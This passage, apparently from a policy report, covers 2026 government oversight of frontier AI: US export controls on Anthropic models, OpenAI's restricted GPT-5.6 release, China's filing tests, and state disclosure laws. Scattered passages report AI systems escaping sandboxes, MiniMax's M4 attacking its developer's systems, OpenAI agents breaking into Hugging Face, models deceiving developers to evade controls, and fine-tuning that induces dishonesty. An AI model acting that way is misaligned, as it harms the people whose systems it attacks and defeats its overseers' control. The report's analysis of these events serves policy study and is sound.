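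The department could reply that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its runnable version. Recovering source code this way is possible but laborious, and the export rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation also seems a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar a Canadian employee from asking a single question.

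Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another basis: an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This could support a narrower rule requiring developers to withhold certain answers from foreign users, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

The government has a stronger case for controlling the weights, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they would probably be of little use once a developer had published an open-weight model.

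On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later. That removed the customer's immediate problem, so the courts may no longer need to decide whether online access is an export. If they don't decide, the government could try the same method again, and developers would have to decide whether to comply, with neither knowing whether it is lawful.

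### How the restriction ended

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, but the letter did not exempt it, perhaps because its users were unknown members of the public. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

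By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's bypass technique, and CAISI had tested it. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

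A dispute over two models already on sale led Anthropic to publicly pledge earlier access for officials to unreleased models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also pledged staff and computing power for government tests.

The government did not explain what standard the new safeguards had met. Lutnick wrote that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). His notice withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the department's evaluation of "diversion risks" but gave no test results. The public knew the wording of the original letter only because Bloomberg published it.

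This silence left room for other explanations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some have claimed that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued an earlier dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The new classifier and CAISI's tests suggest the bypass was at least part of the reason for the order, but they do not explain why officials acted so drastically on a bypass that Anthropic considered minor.

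### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone at launch, but the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

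The request cited general security concerns. Officials wanted to evaluate the model before wider release, and the executive order's framework did not yet exist. No specific flaw or bypass became public, unlike in Anthropic's case.

On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access. It said in a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had told the government about the companies' participation, which could mean only that it kept officials informed. But chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026), which implies that officials could turn a customer away.

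The government made a request, and no licence requirement behind it is publicly known. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a source who said the government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI also had a recent example of what might happen to a developer that displeased the government, since Fable 5 was still offline.

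The administration approved a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model two days later, after a limited preview of 13 days. Neither OpenAI nor the government has publicly identified a new safeguard that secured the approval, or a set of commitments like Anthropic's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials found a problem that OpenAI fixed, found nothing serious, or just needed time to review the model.

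### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now determines which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together did. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that declines a "voluntary" request.

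The view extends beyond the administration's political opponents. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the order a disguised preapproval system when Trump signed it. The writer's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The government says that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no licence. King & Spalding quotes a post in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. According to another Just Security analysis, the order's wording should be taken seriously because the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without authority from Congress, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

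Formally, the government is right about the framework, and OpenAI's agreement to delay a launch does not prove that it had to agree. Anthropic's case is different because Lutnick's letter did require a licence, though for exports rather than releases as such. The order preserved the department's existing powers, so this requirement did not legally contradict it, although Conner calls it a stark contradiction. Still, a developer deciding whether to refuse a request will care more about whether its model could go offline the same evening than about which law the government might use.

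How well the term "licensing" fits therefore depends on what would happen to a developer that refused to comply. No developer has publicly refused since June. OpenAI has since delayed some models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but as far as is publicly known, those decisions came from its own reviews. Two interventions in one month make refusal look risky, but they do not show that every frontier model now needs permission.

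A formal licence could be better for developers in one respect, because a licensing law would normally specify what an applicant must prove and let it challenge a refusal in court. A company that agrees to an informal request gets neither published criteria nor a decision it can easily contest. Rozenshtein objected to the June directive on similar grounds. As Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises it, the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

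Informal control also makes favouritism easier to hide. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model, or delaying a company's release while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

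RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Delays of 13 and 19 days are short, given that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The damage to foreign customers' trust could last longer. A European company that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to keep a Chinese or open-weight model in reserve, even a less capable one.

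### A framework that the public cannot read

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued.

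In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) argues in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws.

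According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government refused on 30 October to release anything more, withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal government deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

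Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn which techniques worry the agency most. But the benchmark and the framework are separate tasks in the order, so officials could presumably describe how a review begins, how long it lasts and who decides without publishing any test questions. The EU also keeps most of what companies tell the AI Office confidential, but it publishes the rules that both must follow.

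The withheld text could also affect testing in other countries. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI and the EU's authorities rely on American companies for access to most of the strongest models, so a restriction on sharing could delay their tests without their knowing why.

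## Pre-release approval in China and disclosure laws elsewhere

In China, a company needs government approval to offer almost any chatbot to the public. California and New York don't require approval, but they make developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and South Korea requires developers to report to a ministry. Chinese officials therefore have the clearest power to stop a release, but they use it mainly to control what a model writes about politics. The American laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers that worry European regulators most.

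### Who has to file in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and let staff use it before filing anything, even though models can escape before release, as American models did during testing in 2026.

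The company assesses its own service and submits the report with its filing, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of the rules that first set out the tests. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, examines the application and can test the service with its own questions. The national CAC then decides. The measures set no deadline, and the process has typically taken several months. A company that builds a product on a model with an accepted filing usually goes through a simpler registration.

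The filing works in practice as an approval, not just a notice, because the company has to wait for the CAC to accept it before launching.

China's filing requirement applies to services offered to the Chinese public rather than to models themselves. Publishing weights for download is not in itself such a service, so the filing is a weak check on the open-weight models that concern other governments.

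### The question banks and pass marks

The tests now come from a national standard, GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support the filing process, so applicants have little reason to use anything else. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, and their own services have to pass its tests.

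The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. Another five are commercial, including the theft of trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An applicant has to reach these marks:

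| What the test covers | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
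| Training data, for each type such as text or images | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand and 98% by software |

A company could pass the first two tests with a model that refused to discuss politics at all. The third test prevents this because it uses questions the model should answer, which must cover China's political system, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model has to discuss these subjects without writing anything forbidden.

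The question bank gives most weight to politics and discrimination. It needs at least 50 questions for each of those 17 risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the seven risks to other people's rights could therefore account for as few as

7 × 20 / 2,000 = 7%

of the total. A model that failed every one of these questions and passed all the others would score 93%, enough to pass. The refusal tests would not necessarily catch it, because they need to cover only politics and discrimination.

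The 90% mark also gives every failure equal weight, whether the answer helped someone poison a neighbour or infringed a trademark. That may be tolerable for everyday content, where one bad answer usually does limited damage, but it would be far too lenient for weapons, where a single answer could do serious damage.

The controls also bar a company from using a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

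*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that other countries recognise some of the listed risks, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, while the rules on Chinese politics and history are specific to the country's censored internet. In the introduction to its translation of the final standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

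### Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to break into networks, help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. An answer about explosives might fail for promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the standard includes no test of what a model can do with its refusals removed. Its more conventional security rules require companies to look for backdoors in the model, audit their development software, and separate the computers that train the model from those that serve users.

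The earlier technical document told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, malicious software, and biological and chemical weapons. The new standard does not repeat this in its requirements or its list of risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which experts wrote under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, so a company can launch a chatbot without satisfying it.

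Officials have become more worried about hacking since Anthropic announced Mythos. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports on an article in the CAC's journal by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The minister named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. But the first of his six warnings was that AI threatened political and ideological security. In July, Chinese authorities began building a new safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the problems the benchmark addresses. These problems are closer to officials' older concerns than to their new ones about hacking.

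Chinese researchers have gone further than the rules require. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed 13 models, eight from Chinese companies, for cyber offence, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. An earlier version of the study also covered biological and chemical risks. The models quickly solved easy and medium hacking exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their errors. That finding was out of date within months, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack.

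The researchers also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5% of the data in its further training was faulty. A check for forbidden content could easily miss such data. The risks in the study overlap considerably with the EU's list, but the laboratory chose models that were already available, so its results came too late to influence their release.

Two announcements around the beginning of December 2026 are the best evidence that Chinese companies take these risks seriously. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes MiniMax's tests of its new M4 model. In these tests, M4 broke published encryption methods, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems.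 The company restricted some abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

The filing standard did not require either company to do this, and a model as capable as M4 could pass every content test. MiniMax's approach resembles the trusted access that American developers offer, but it may not last if the weights become public.

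Liability might also encourage caution. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A court could therefore examine whether a company tested an agent properly, but only after the agent had caused harm.

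### Which developers California and New York cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a right-leaning think tank.

Both the California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens of training text to reach it:

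6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also counts the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training would exceed the threshold after another 3 × 10²⁵.

The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers. In California, these are developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, including affiliated companies, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York uses the same figure. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would be exempt from most of the law, no matter how dangerous its model was.

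### What developers have to publish

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside testers and protects unreleased weights. New York defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

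The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the same timing for California. In New York, every developer above the compute threshold must state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. As in the EU, the developer can publish on launch day without waiting for a reply. But the public sees the report, whereas most of an EU Model Report stays with the AI Office. New York lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

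New York's law leaves less uncertainty than the EU's about limited releases. It defines deploying a model as making it available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A programme like Project Glasswing would probably count as deployment, since the partners used Mythos Preview to repair their own software. The model would also have to be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A partner such as JPMorganChase, which has its headquarters there, could easily satisfy that condition.

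New York also gets information about models that are never released to customers. Large developers must send a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. If OpenAI staff had kept using the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's summary could have included its risks.

### Incidents and penalties

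New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they have good reason to believe one has happened. California allows 15 days. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger, according to the New York text and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025).

How a disclosure law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents. New York's law might not cover a similar attack. It counts theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did when the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only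 outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and only if the risk of catastrophe materially increases. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because its agents were in a hacking test, but the state could reply that the test was designed to produce exploits, not deception of OpenAI.

The penalties in California and New York are small. CMS puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation and calls it "hardly a major disincentive". New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

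New York can also penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. SaferAI had already found most of their frameworks vague.

Neither state prohibits developers from releasing a dangerous model. New York does prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and failing to file it costs $1,000 a day.

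### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that governments know too little to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, warns that regulating early may entrench the wrong methods but waiting leaves people exposed. It recommends that developers disclose their evidence so that officials can check it and write better rules later. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point.

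This argument supports disclosure as a first step, and California is already preparing to go further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop safety plans that revive parts of it, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office proposes that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

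Newsom has already signed two laws that could supply the testers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. The rest needs new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Lawmakers introduced several AI bills on the first day of the new session in December, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers.

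### Attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

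Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal to override state laws for three years, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A September Senate draft would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the Senate draft, a possible federal veto would replace developers' state disclosure duties.

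Neither had become law by early December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the House draft, which could conflict with California's newest proposals. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the varied state laws to survive the midterm elections, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

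### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets safety duties for AI systems whose training used more computing power than a threshold the government chooses. The implementing decree set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California and New York, and added conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign developers need a representative in South Korea to submit the report for them. Article 32 does not require a company to get the ministry's approval before release or to publish its assessment.

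If a company breaks these rules, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The duties already apply, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so the first could not come before January 2027. For a large developer, the order matters far more than the fine. But the ministry can issue an order only after a violation, so it would struggle to stop a dangerous model whose developer had carried out and reported its assessment properly.

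| Place | Required before release | Who sees it | Can the authority say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A safety assessment and an accepted filing, for services to the public | The CAC and its provincial offices | Yes |
| California | A published framework from large developers, and a transparency report by launch day | The public | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | The public, and the state's new AI office for the statement | Not on safety grounds |
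| South Korea | Risk assessment and reduction for the largest systems, with no approval step | The Ministry of Science and ICT | Not in advance, but it can order a company to end a violation |
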